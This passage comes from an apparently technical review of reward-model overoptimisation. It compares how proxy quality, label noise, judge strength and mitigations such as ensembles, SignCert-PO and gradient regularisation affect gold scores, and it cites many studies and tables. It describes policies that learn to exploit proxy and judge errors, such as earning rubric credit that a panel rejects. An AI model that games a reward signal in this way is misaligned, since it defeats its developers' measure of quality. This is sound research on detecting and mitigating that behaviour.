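Error size matters because the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(proxy score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by d points, the response's weight is too large by a factor of e^(d/β). For an error of one point, this factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

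*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive an exact formula for the gold score lost by training on a proxy instead of the gold reward. The loss depends on e^(error/β), so a weaker penalty can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one.

They also show how to predict the ideal policy's gold score before training, from the starting policy's responses alone:

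predicted gold score = average of [gold score × e^(proxy score/β)] / average of [e^(proxy score/β)]

The earlier example, with two common responses of quality 0.9 and 0.6 and a rare one of quality 0.4, shows what this adds to agreement. Average quality starts at 0.74. Suppose that one proxy scores the three responses 1, 0 and 1.1, and another scores them 1, 0 and 3. The proxies rank the responses identically, so they have the same 92% agreement and would give identical results under best-of-n. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policies differ:

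| β | Average quality, third response scores 1.1 | Average quality, third response scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Weakening the penalty from 2 to 0.5 improves the policy with one proxy and ruins it with the other.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues blame part of this problem on Bradley-Terry training, which they say leaves the size of a reward model's errors unconstrained. This criticism is strongest when the labels contain no noise, as in most synthetic experiments, because training can keep widening the reward gap between two responses without contradicting a label. It is weaker with human labels, because disagreement between people indicates how large the gap should be. If 73% of people prefer one response, for example, the Bradley-Terry loss favours a gap of about 1.

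About 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough for a stable prediction, but a weak penalty required more because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average. A sample of that size would also miss an overrated response that the starting policy writes once in a million times. The paper's main tests used the same reward model as both proxy and gold evaluator, so they did not measure how well the estimator predicts gold scores when the two are different models.

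Real training may also fall short of the ideal policy. In tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible for its KL divergence, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below it. Best-of-n also comes close to the limit in the normal model. With n = 16, it raises the proxy score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the most any policy with the same KL divergence could achieve is 1.92. The formula therefore predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of a particular PPO run, though it can still help identify a bad combination of proxy and penalty.

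### What to measure alongside agreement

Each gap in what agreement measures has a statistic that would help to fill it:

| What agreement leaves out | Added statistic | Gold judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether errors favour the highest scores | Gold score of the top-scoring responses, or their win rate against random ones | A few hundred verdicts |
| Extreme overrating | The highest proxy scores in a very large sample, with a gold check of those responses | A few dozen |
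| Whether the ranking survives training | On-policy agreement, including pairs of old and new responses | New verdicts at each checkpoint |
| The size of score differences | Reward variance on the policy's responses, on a common scale | None |
| The combined effect of the errors at a given β | Predicted gold score from reweighted samples | Numerical gold scores for every sample |

Reward variance is the easiest measure to add. It equals half the average squared difference between the proxy scores of two responses to the same prompt, so an experimenter can compute it from the pairs already sampled from the policy to measure agreement.

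The check on top-scoring responses is probably the most useful one for a team that relies on human judges. For each prompt, the team draws 16 responses, takes the one with the highest proxy score and asks people to compare it with a random response from the same policy. With the two proxies that have 90% agreement, people who judged as the gold evaluator does would prefer the selected response more than 90% of the time for the first proxy and about 41% of the time for the second.

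## How does proxy quality affect the amount of overoptimisation?

A better proxy should let a policy improve further before its gold score starts to fall. To test this, experimenters train proxies of varying quality against the same gold evaluator and compare the gold-score curves.

Researchers can lower a proxy's quality by using a smaller model, training it on fewer pairs, reversing some of the labels, or replacing a strong judge model with a weaker one. These changes cause different errors. A small model misses distinctions it cannot represent, while too few pairs leave gaps that vary from one training set to the next. The errors from randomly reversed labels partly cancel out as the data grow, but a weak judge makes the same mistakes every time, which a policy can learn to exploit.

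### Curves for proxies of different sizes

Gao and colleagues compared proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on 90,000 noise-free pairs and used with the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They found that the gold curves follow simple formulas when distance from the starting policy is d = √KL and the gold score starts at zero:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

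Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

Under best-of-n, α and β both change smoothly with proxy size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changes, so nearly all the difference between proxies is in β. In both cases β falls as the proxy grows, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gain in robustness because they attribute the β term mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data.

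The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. This table uses invented coefficients, with α fixed at 1:

| β | Peak gain | n at the peak | Gain at n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 12 | −0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1,400 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | About 200 billion | 2.16 |

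With β at 0.1, an experimenter who stopped at n = 60,000 would see no overoptimisation, although the formula predicts a peak at a larger n. A finding of "no decline" therefore holds only up to the amount of optimisation tested.

The peak is even more sensitive to β under reinforcement learning, where it occurs at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

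Policy size mattered much less than proxy size. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Proxies that have learned almost nothing

These formulas describe only proxies that have learned something useful. Gao and colleagues excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend.

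Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons also did little better than guessing, whatever their size, and optimising against them raised the gold score very little. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach this threshold, although the authors warn that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

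More training on the same pairs barely lowered the loss on held-out pairs. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. For a well-calibrated proxy that is equally confident about every pair, losses of 0.686 and 0.655 correspond to about 56% and 64% agreement.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of the combination of model size and training data that produced that loss. They found what they call weak evidence for this in gold scores after best-of-1,000 selection. If the pattern is real, held-out loss measured before optimisation could predict much of the result. The experiment did not include noisy labels or biased judges, so the pattern would apply only to changes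 in model size and data.

### How much does extra data raise the peak?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gold gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Keeping the policy within a KL divergence of K limits how selective it can be, roughly as if it were choosing the best of e^K responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain can be at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy.

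The M limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. In the paper's model, the quality of each response is independent of the others, so the comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best find the top one among about 2pM. With p at 1%, the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for 100,000 comparisons and 4.4 for a million.

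Optimising beyond the smaller of the two limits brings no further benefit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, where KL divergence is about log n − 1, n should therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data.

However, this theory explains why gains stop but not why the gold score falls. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the data, so optimising harder against it cannot lower the expected gold score. A decline must come from errors that a trained reward model makes and the ideal proxy does not, such as overrating unfamiliar responses.

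To test the data limit, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold gain at any n up to 8,192, then fitted a line relating that peak to a function of M. They repeated the analysis with a method that approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

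With noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. With noisy labels, tested on the two smaller proxies, it explained about 95% to 96%. The pattern therefore held even though 33.6% of the 300,000 labels in the noisy runs were reversed from their noise-free values. These reversals were more likely on close pairs, as human disagreements are, so they probably did less damage than the same number spread evenly across all pairs.

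The fits clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M. For that proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% and log M explained 99.0%, but log M fit slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

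The experiment supports the formula better than it supports the explanation behind it. The test responses answered new prompts, so all the gains came from the proxy's ability to generalise, which the theory represents only through the fraction p. The researchers also increased the amount of data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit of more data may come from more varied prompts. Because the researchers used gold scores to find each peak, the fitted gains are what a developer could achieve if they knew exactly when to stop.

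### Does overoptimisation require noisy labels?

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that the rise and fall appeared with inconsistent annotators but not with a consistent one. It appeared when the labels came from crowdworkers or from a pool of 13 simulated annotators (language models with different prompts) with 25% of the verdicts reversed at random, but not when they came from GPT-4 with a single prompt.

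The table gives each source's variability, meaning how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others. The last column shows how often people preferred the PPO policy's responses to those of an OpenAI model. The starting policy's win rate was 44%.

| Source of labels | Variability | Did the win rate rise and then fall? | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
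| 13 simulated annotators with noise | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the crowdworkers' majority verdict on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The difference between the curves therefore could not have been predicted from agreement with people. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so lead to overoptimisation. In a further test, overoptimisation was strongest with both the pool and the added noise, but it also seemed to occur with the noise alone.

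However, the comparison changed the judge as well as the labels. GPT-4, with the same prompt, both labelled the training pairs and judged the resulting policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its biases would have kept winning. Under that judge, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but with human labels and human judges, PPO did better. The decline may therefore have been missing partly because GPT-4 could not detect it.

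Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise is not essential. Their proxies were mostly much smaller than the AlpacaFarm reward models, so noise is probably one of several ways to make a proxy poor enough for the decline to appear within the experiment's budget.

AlpacaFarm also found that PPO with noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to simulated judges, but people saw no improvement. Noise alone cannot explain this, since the crowdworkers' labels were also inconsistent and produced the best policy. The simulated annotators' preferences probably differed from people's in ways that the policy learned to exploit.

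Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies, four per setting, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs labelled by one gold model, with either none or 25% of the labels reversed. They then applied best-of-n to 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts. The rise and fall sometimes appeared without reversed labels, but it was more pronounced with them and easier to see when the proxy had learned from fewer pairs.

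In some other runs, the gold score fell from the start, which the authors suggest can happen when the errors of a proxy trained on more data appear at small n. In others, it first stayed flat or fell, then rose at large n, which they call "reward grokking". They leave its cause to future work.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the gold score under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows. This is too strong. Suppose that a response with a higher proxy score than a share u of the others has a gold score of u − u^10 + 0.5u^100. The average gold score is then:

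n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.5n/(n + 100)

The gold score is 0.41 for a single sample, rises to 0.53 at n = 3, falls to 0.31 at n = 50 and rises again to 0.49 at n = 5,000. The gold score can therefore recover after a fall, but an early recovery does not guarantee that the proxy is safe at larger n.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to satisfy rubrics for medical and science questions, varying only the training judge. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. Their three-judge panel served as the gold evaluator.

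Agreement here is the share of rubric criteria on which the training judge matched the panel's majority, so it is not comparable with pairwise agreement. The researchers also measured an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Measurement | Weak judge | Strong judge |
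|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% at step 200 | 31.9% at step 350 |
| Final HealthBench score | 27.7% | 31.6% |

HealthBench is a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak judge gained about 6 points on it, then lost 1.6 of them. The policy trained against the strong judge gained almost 9 points and kept nearly all of them. Each setting had only one training run, so the 1.6-point fall is weaker evidence than the large and steady difference in exploitation rates.

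The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, and accepted statements that were merely related to the right point. Using a larger policy did not prevent exploitation. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate on medical questions rose by about 25 points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

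Overall quality, as judged by the panel without the rubric, fell even with the strong judge. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science, on a seven-point scale. The strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but it could not correct for what the rubric left out.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also compares judges of different sizes. When the judges answered directly, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 Elo with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. All three peaks came between steps 420 and 460 of a run of about 460 steps, so there was little time for a decline to appear. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter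 model did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

The same paper has a clear example of a better proxy leading to more overoptimisation. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold labels about 60% of the time before training and 83% afterwards. The policy trained with the better judge peaked at 803 Elo but had fallen to 501 by step 460. With the untrained judge, the policy peaked lower but was at 542 at the same step.

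### Where is the rise and fall clearest?

Together these results suggest that the size of the decline first increases and then decreases as proxy quality improves:

| Proxy | Gold curve within the budget | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Close to guessing | Little rise, so little gain to lose | Gao and colleagues, below about 2,000 comparisons |
| Partly accurate | Rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues; Khalaf and colleagues; the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues |
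| Very accurate | Rises and stays near its peak | The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues, on HealthBench |

For best-of-n, logic supports the two ends of this pattern. A proxy that scores responses at random selects a random response at any n, so the gold score does not change, while a proxy that ranks every response correctly can only raise the gold score. Any decline must therefore occur between these extremes, and the experiments show that it does. We can only infer that the decline grows smoothly to a single maximum and then shrinks as the proxy improves, because none of these studies trained proxies across the whole range from guessing to near-perfect agreement and ran them all to the same KL divergence.

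The first row applies only to proxies whose errors are close to random. A proxy can also have 50% agreement by ranking half of all pairs correctly for good reasons and the other half wrongly for consistent bad reasons. Optimising against that proxy can lower the gold score from the start, as happened in some runs by Khalaf and colleagues. Under reinforcement learning, even a random reward may damage the policy, because training still changes it.

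The level of agreement at which one row gives way to the next is also not yet known. It depends on the optimisation budget, as the invented β values illustrated, and on the type of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate. Policies trained against a proxy with 80% agreement might therefore decline clearly in one experiment and not at all in another.

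## How does proxy quality change which mitigation looks best?

The proxy a team uses to test a mitigation affects how much there is for the mitigation to fix, because a worse proxy gives the policy more errors to exploit. The choice of proxy can also affect which of two mitigations performs better.

### The case for a proxy of intermediate quality

When a policy trains against an imperfect proxy, the proxy's correct rankings raise the gold score and its exploited errors lower it. A mitigation typically recovers part of the loss but also gives up part of the gain, because it makes the policy more cautious. In this invented example, mitigation A recovers 80% of the loss and gives up 10% of the gain, while mitigation B recovers 40% and gives up 2%:

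| Proxy | Gain from correct rankings | Loss from exploited errors | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to guessing | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Intermediate | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.54 | +0.30 |
| Nearly perfect | 2.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

With the worst proxy, mitigation can recover almost nothing, and no realistic experiment could distinguish mitigation A from mitigation B. Neither mitigation helps with the best proxy. With the intermediate proxy, both clearly help, and by clearly different amounts, which is the argument for using it to test them.

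The objection is that, in the same table, A is the better choice with the intermediate proxy but the worse choice with the nearly perfect one. A developer with a very good reward model who adopted A because of the intermediate test would end up with a worse policy than one who did nothing.

Experimenters do adjust proxy quality towards the middle range, where results are informative. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reversed 25% of the preference labels in many of their experiments, mainly to imitate human disagreement. In one set of best-of-n runs, they also did so because overoptimisation was otherwise hard to see. Ackermann and colleagues instead wanted more accurate reward models. They doubled the preference data for their two smaller models on AlpacaFarm from 43,008 pairs to 86,016, because the reward models trained on the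 smaller amount were too inaccurate to use.

These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they do not make the proxy typical of real ones. Coste and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 60% to 75%. If each labeller is wrong 25% of the time, two labellers agree on only 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of that range.

### The same task with a strict reward and a weak one

The clearest evidence that proxy quality changes a mitigation's value comes from school maths problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same policies against either the easily fooled judge model described earlier or a rule that checked the final answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems, averaged over three runs for the smaller policy.

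| Policy and reward | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5B, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely lowered the larger policy's. With the judge, it raised the smaller policy's score by 3.5 points and kept the larger policy from collapsing completely. A team that tested the penalty only with the rule would have rejected it.

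Gradient regularisation helped in all four cases. This need not contradict the idea that when the reward is nearly perfect, a mitigation can only do harm, because the rule-based reward was not that close to perfect. It gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format, and the policy trained without a mitigation focused too much on format. Regularisation may also make training more stable, whatever the reward. The comparison with the KL penalty is uneven, because the researchers used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation and did not tune the strength of either method on these problems.

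Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had little effect beyond that of early stopping, partly because they compared policies at the same KL divergence instead of after the same amount of training. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold score.

A penalty that only slows the policy down can still look useful after a fixed number of steps. If the proxy is poor enough for the gold score to peak early, the slower policy's score will have fallen less by the end. With a better proxy, the gold score may still be rising at the last step, and the same penalty will then seem only to lower it. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with only one size of proxy, at 1.2 billion parameters, and with noise-free labels, so their result may not hold for weaker or noisier proxies.

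### Ensembles with clean and noisy labels

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes their mean. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

UWO score = mean − λ × variance

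Suppose five reward models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. The second scores higher under the worst-case rule, 1.5 to 1. It also scores higher under UWO with λ at 0.5, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score to 0.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of three sizes. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same 46,000 pairs and differed only in their random seed. The table shows how often the gold model scored responses obtained with each ensemble higher than those obtained with a single member, after best-of-12,500 selection or PPO.

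| Proxy size | Labels reversed | Best-of-n: mean | Best-of-n: worst case | Best-of-n: UWO | PPO: mean | PPO: worst case | PPO: UWO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | None | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44M | 25% | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 7M | 25% | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B | 25% | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

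Label noise increased the benefit of ensembles, but the size of the increase depends on the measure. The paper reports that ensembles raised the gold score under best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Win rates in the first two rows differ by only 1 to 3 points. Percentages of a gold score are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary and the baseline falls when labels are noisy. For example, a gain of 0.3 is 30% of a baseline of 1.0 but 75% of a baseline of 0.4.

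Noisy labels also gave mixed evidence on which rule is best. Under best-of-n, the mean overoptimised with noisy labels but not with clean ones, while the other two rules did not overoptimise with either. This supports the case for a weaker proxy, since the mean had a weakness that did not appear with clean labels. But UWO's lead over the mean in win rate at the largest n was 2.3 points with clean labels and only 0.4 with noisy ones.

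The last row fits less well with the idea that better proxies benefit less from mitigation. Under best-of-n, ensembles of the largest proxies had by far the biggest advantage over their members, possibly because a large model can memorise wrong labels over five passes through the data, so each member makes erratic errors that the others can correct. The largest proxies also may not have been the most accurate. The paper gives only a single range for validation accuracy, 60% to 75%, so readers cannot match each ensemble's benefit to its members' accuracy.

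Small differences in held-out loss did not predict which individual proxies would be overoptimised. Of the five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss was not overoptimised under best-of-n, while others with lower losses were.

With PPO, ensembles alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to the worst-case rule or UWO removed it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and the policy improved much less.

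### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. Ensembles were less prone to reward hacking than single reward models, especially when each member had its own pretraining run, but some kinds of hacking persisted. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Because all the members rewarded these patterns, combining their scores could not remove the problem.

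An experiment with a gold model would probably miss this kind of failure, because any bias that the gold model shares with its proxies counts as correct. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which does not favour any style, so an ensemble has a better chance of cancelling the resulting errors.

Ensembles also have a technical weakness that researchers running a small experiment could mistake for a limit of the method. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so one member may score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do. The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, would then nearly always use that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

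Ono and colleagues found that UWO did worse than both standard training and the starting policy in one setting, Pythia 1B on summaries, where it finished with a win rate of 6.1%. Replacing the ensemble's 410-million-parameter members with 1-billion-parameter ones gave 5.9%. They used three members, and Coste and colleagues had seen a noticeable improvement from three to four, but the lack of a fourth member is unlikely to explain such a large failure.

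### Six settings and five methods

SignCert-PO leaves the reward model alone and changes how the policy learns from it. The last layer of a reward model converts a list of numbers, the response's features, into a score by taking a weighted sum. SignCert-PO calculates how far those weights would have to move to reverse the sign of a response's advantage, and scales the advantage accordingly:

radius = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

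weight = 1 − ε / radius

Suppose ε is 0.1. A response with an advantage of 0.6 and a distance of 3 has a radius of 0.2 and a weight of 0.5, so its effect on training is halved. A response with an advantage of 0.1 and a distance of 2 has a radius of 0.05 and a weight of −1, so training pushes the policy in the opposite direction. The experimenter sets ε through a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the method reverses the updates for 40% of the responses in each batch.

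Most of the benefit on Pythia 1B came from relying less on responses whose reward was near the group average. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage, without the features, reached 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for standard training.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with UWO and two other mitigations. BSPO tries to keep the policy among responses that the policy behind the reward model's training data could plausibly have written. AdvPO lowers the reward where the reward model seems uncertain, which it estimates from the features and the original preference data. The table gives final win rates in per cent:

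| Task and policy | Starting policy | Standard | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
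| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO led in five settings, but the order of the other methods changed a lot. BSPO was best on summaries with Qwen 1.5B, 12 points ahead of SignCert-PO, and each method's three runs varied by only a point or two. On the two larger summarisation models, BSPO did much worse than standard training, though those results come from single runs. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO and wrote their own versions, so a poor result could be due to their implementation.

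SignCert-PO's lead over standard training was largest where standard training did worst, which suggests that it helps most with weak proxies. But chance would produce part of this pattern, because the lead is SignCert-PO's win rate minus that of standard training, and a standard run that scores low by chance makes the lead larger. A fair test would need a measure of proxy quality that doesn't depend on the standard run's win rate.

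### More preference data

Ono and colleagues came closer to such a test by training the proxies on more preference pairs. The table gives the resulting win rates:

| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B: standard | Pythia 1B: SignCert-PO, threshold 0.4 | Pythia 1B: SignCert-PO, best threshold | Qwen 1.5B: standard | Qwen 1.5B: SignCert-PO, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
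| About 0.6 million | 63.3% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 43.0% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The paper concludes that SignCert-PO helps most when data are limited and does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. The Pythia results support the first claim, since the gain was largest, at 39 points, with the least data. As the data grew, the gain fell to 5 points, rose to 23 and then fell to −8.

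Only the first row averages three runs. Standard training with the least data had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs, so a single-run difference of 5 or 8 points could easily be chance, though the 23-point gain probably is not. With 2.3 million pairs, all six thresholds scored 8 to 21 points below standard training, which is stronger evidence of real harm than the best threshold's score alone.

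Ono and colleagues attribute the results with the most data to the reward model overfitting. Yet at a threshold of 0.4, on-policy agreement averaged 69.2% over the run, compared with 59.8% under standard training. The method kept the policy where the reward model was more accurate, but the policy was still 21 points worse.

The Qwen results show that mitigation does not always help when the proxy is weak. With 116,000 pairs there was plenty of room to improve, since more data raised the standard win rate by 28 points. SignCert-PO achieved none of that improvement, while BSPO achieved some.

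On Pythia, improving the proxy helped about as much as the mitigation. Standard training with 600,000 pairs reached 63.3%, while SignCert-PO with 116,000 pairs reached 60.0%. Retraining the reward model during the run, with the reweighting method described earlier, raised standard training to 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO raised this to 62.3%, a gain of 5 points, compared with 39 without retraining. The two runs with retraining used only one seed each.

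The original 39-point gap also depends on a low baseline. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the same task with the same gold model, and their standard method reached 62.2%. They had 278,496 preference pairs, which could explain the difference. They also tuned the KL penalty between 0.03 and 0.08, while Ono and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between. If a penalty in that range would have prevented the collapse, much of SignCert-PO's advantage came from the baseline settings rather than the quality of the proxy.

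### Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Gradient regularisation is based on the idea that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy, where small changes to a response greatly change its score. If true quality varies smoothly, the proxy must be wrong around such peaks. The gradient shows which small change to the policy would raise the reward fastest, and its length shows how fast. Ackermann and colleagues therefore penalise its length:

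objective = average proxy reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

To estimate the penalty's effect, the training code computes the gradient, moves the policy's parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients is used to move the policy towards flatter regions. The method cannot help with a broad region that the proxy overrates evenly, and the researchers warn that it might even lead the policy there.

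Reference resets periodically move the KL penalty's reference point, usually every 200 steps. In theory, the ideal policy after k rounds with a penalty of β is the same as after one round with a penalty of β/k. In practice, neither a weaker penalty from the start nor one that weakened in steps matched the gold score of resets. Ackermann and colleagues think the advantage comes from the path training takes, because the policy settles into a flatter region late in each round.

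The three repetitions of the AlpacaFarm experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model show how the methods performed with different reward models. Each repetition ran a separate pipeline, starting from supervised fine-tuning, and the third had the most accurate reward model.

| Pipeline | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
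| Second | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Third | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

The paper presents this as evidence that gradient regularisation is robust to a weak reward model. Gradient regularisation's lead over the KL penalty was fairly steady across the pipelines. Reference resets went from 2.8 points behind the KL penalty in the first pipeline to 3.9 points ahead in the third, where the reward model was best and resets ranked first.

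That reversal is weak evidence. If each win rate came from about 500 prompts, the 8-point swing between resets and gradient regularisation would have a standard error of about 4 points, or somewhat less because the methods share prompts. The pipelines also differed in starting policy and preference data, not just in reward model accuracy.

Results on summaries show the opposite pattern, with resets helping most for the smallest models, which presumably also had the weakest reward models. Resets beat standard training by 16 points with both Pythia 1B and Qwen 0.5B, by 8 points with Pythia 2.8B and not at all with Qwen 1.5B. Gradient regularisation did less well on that task. In single runs with Pythia 1B at four strengths, it reached at most 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, though those runs may have differed in length.

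The AlpacaFarm results across model sizes also don't fit a simple rule that mitigation helps more when the proxy is weaker. The best mitigation beat unrestrained training by 5.7 points with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 15.0 points with the 3-billion-parameter model. Each reward model started from the policy it would train, so proxy size and policy size increased together.

### When equal agreement hides different errors

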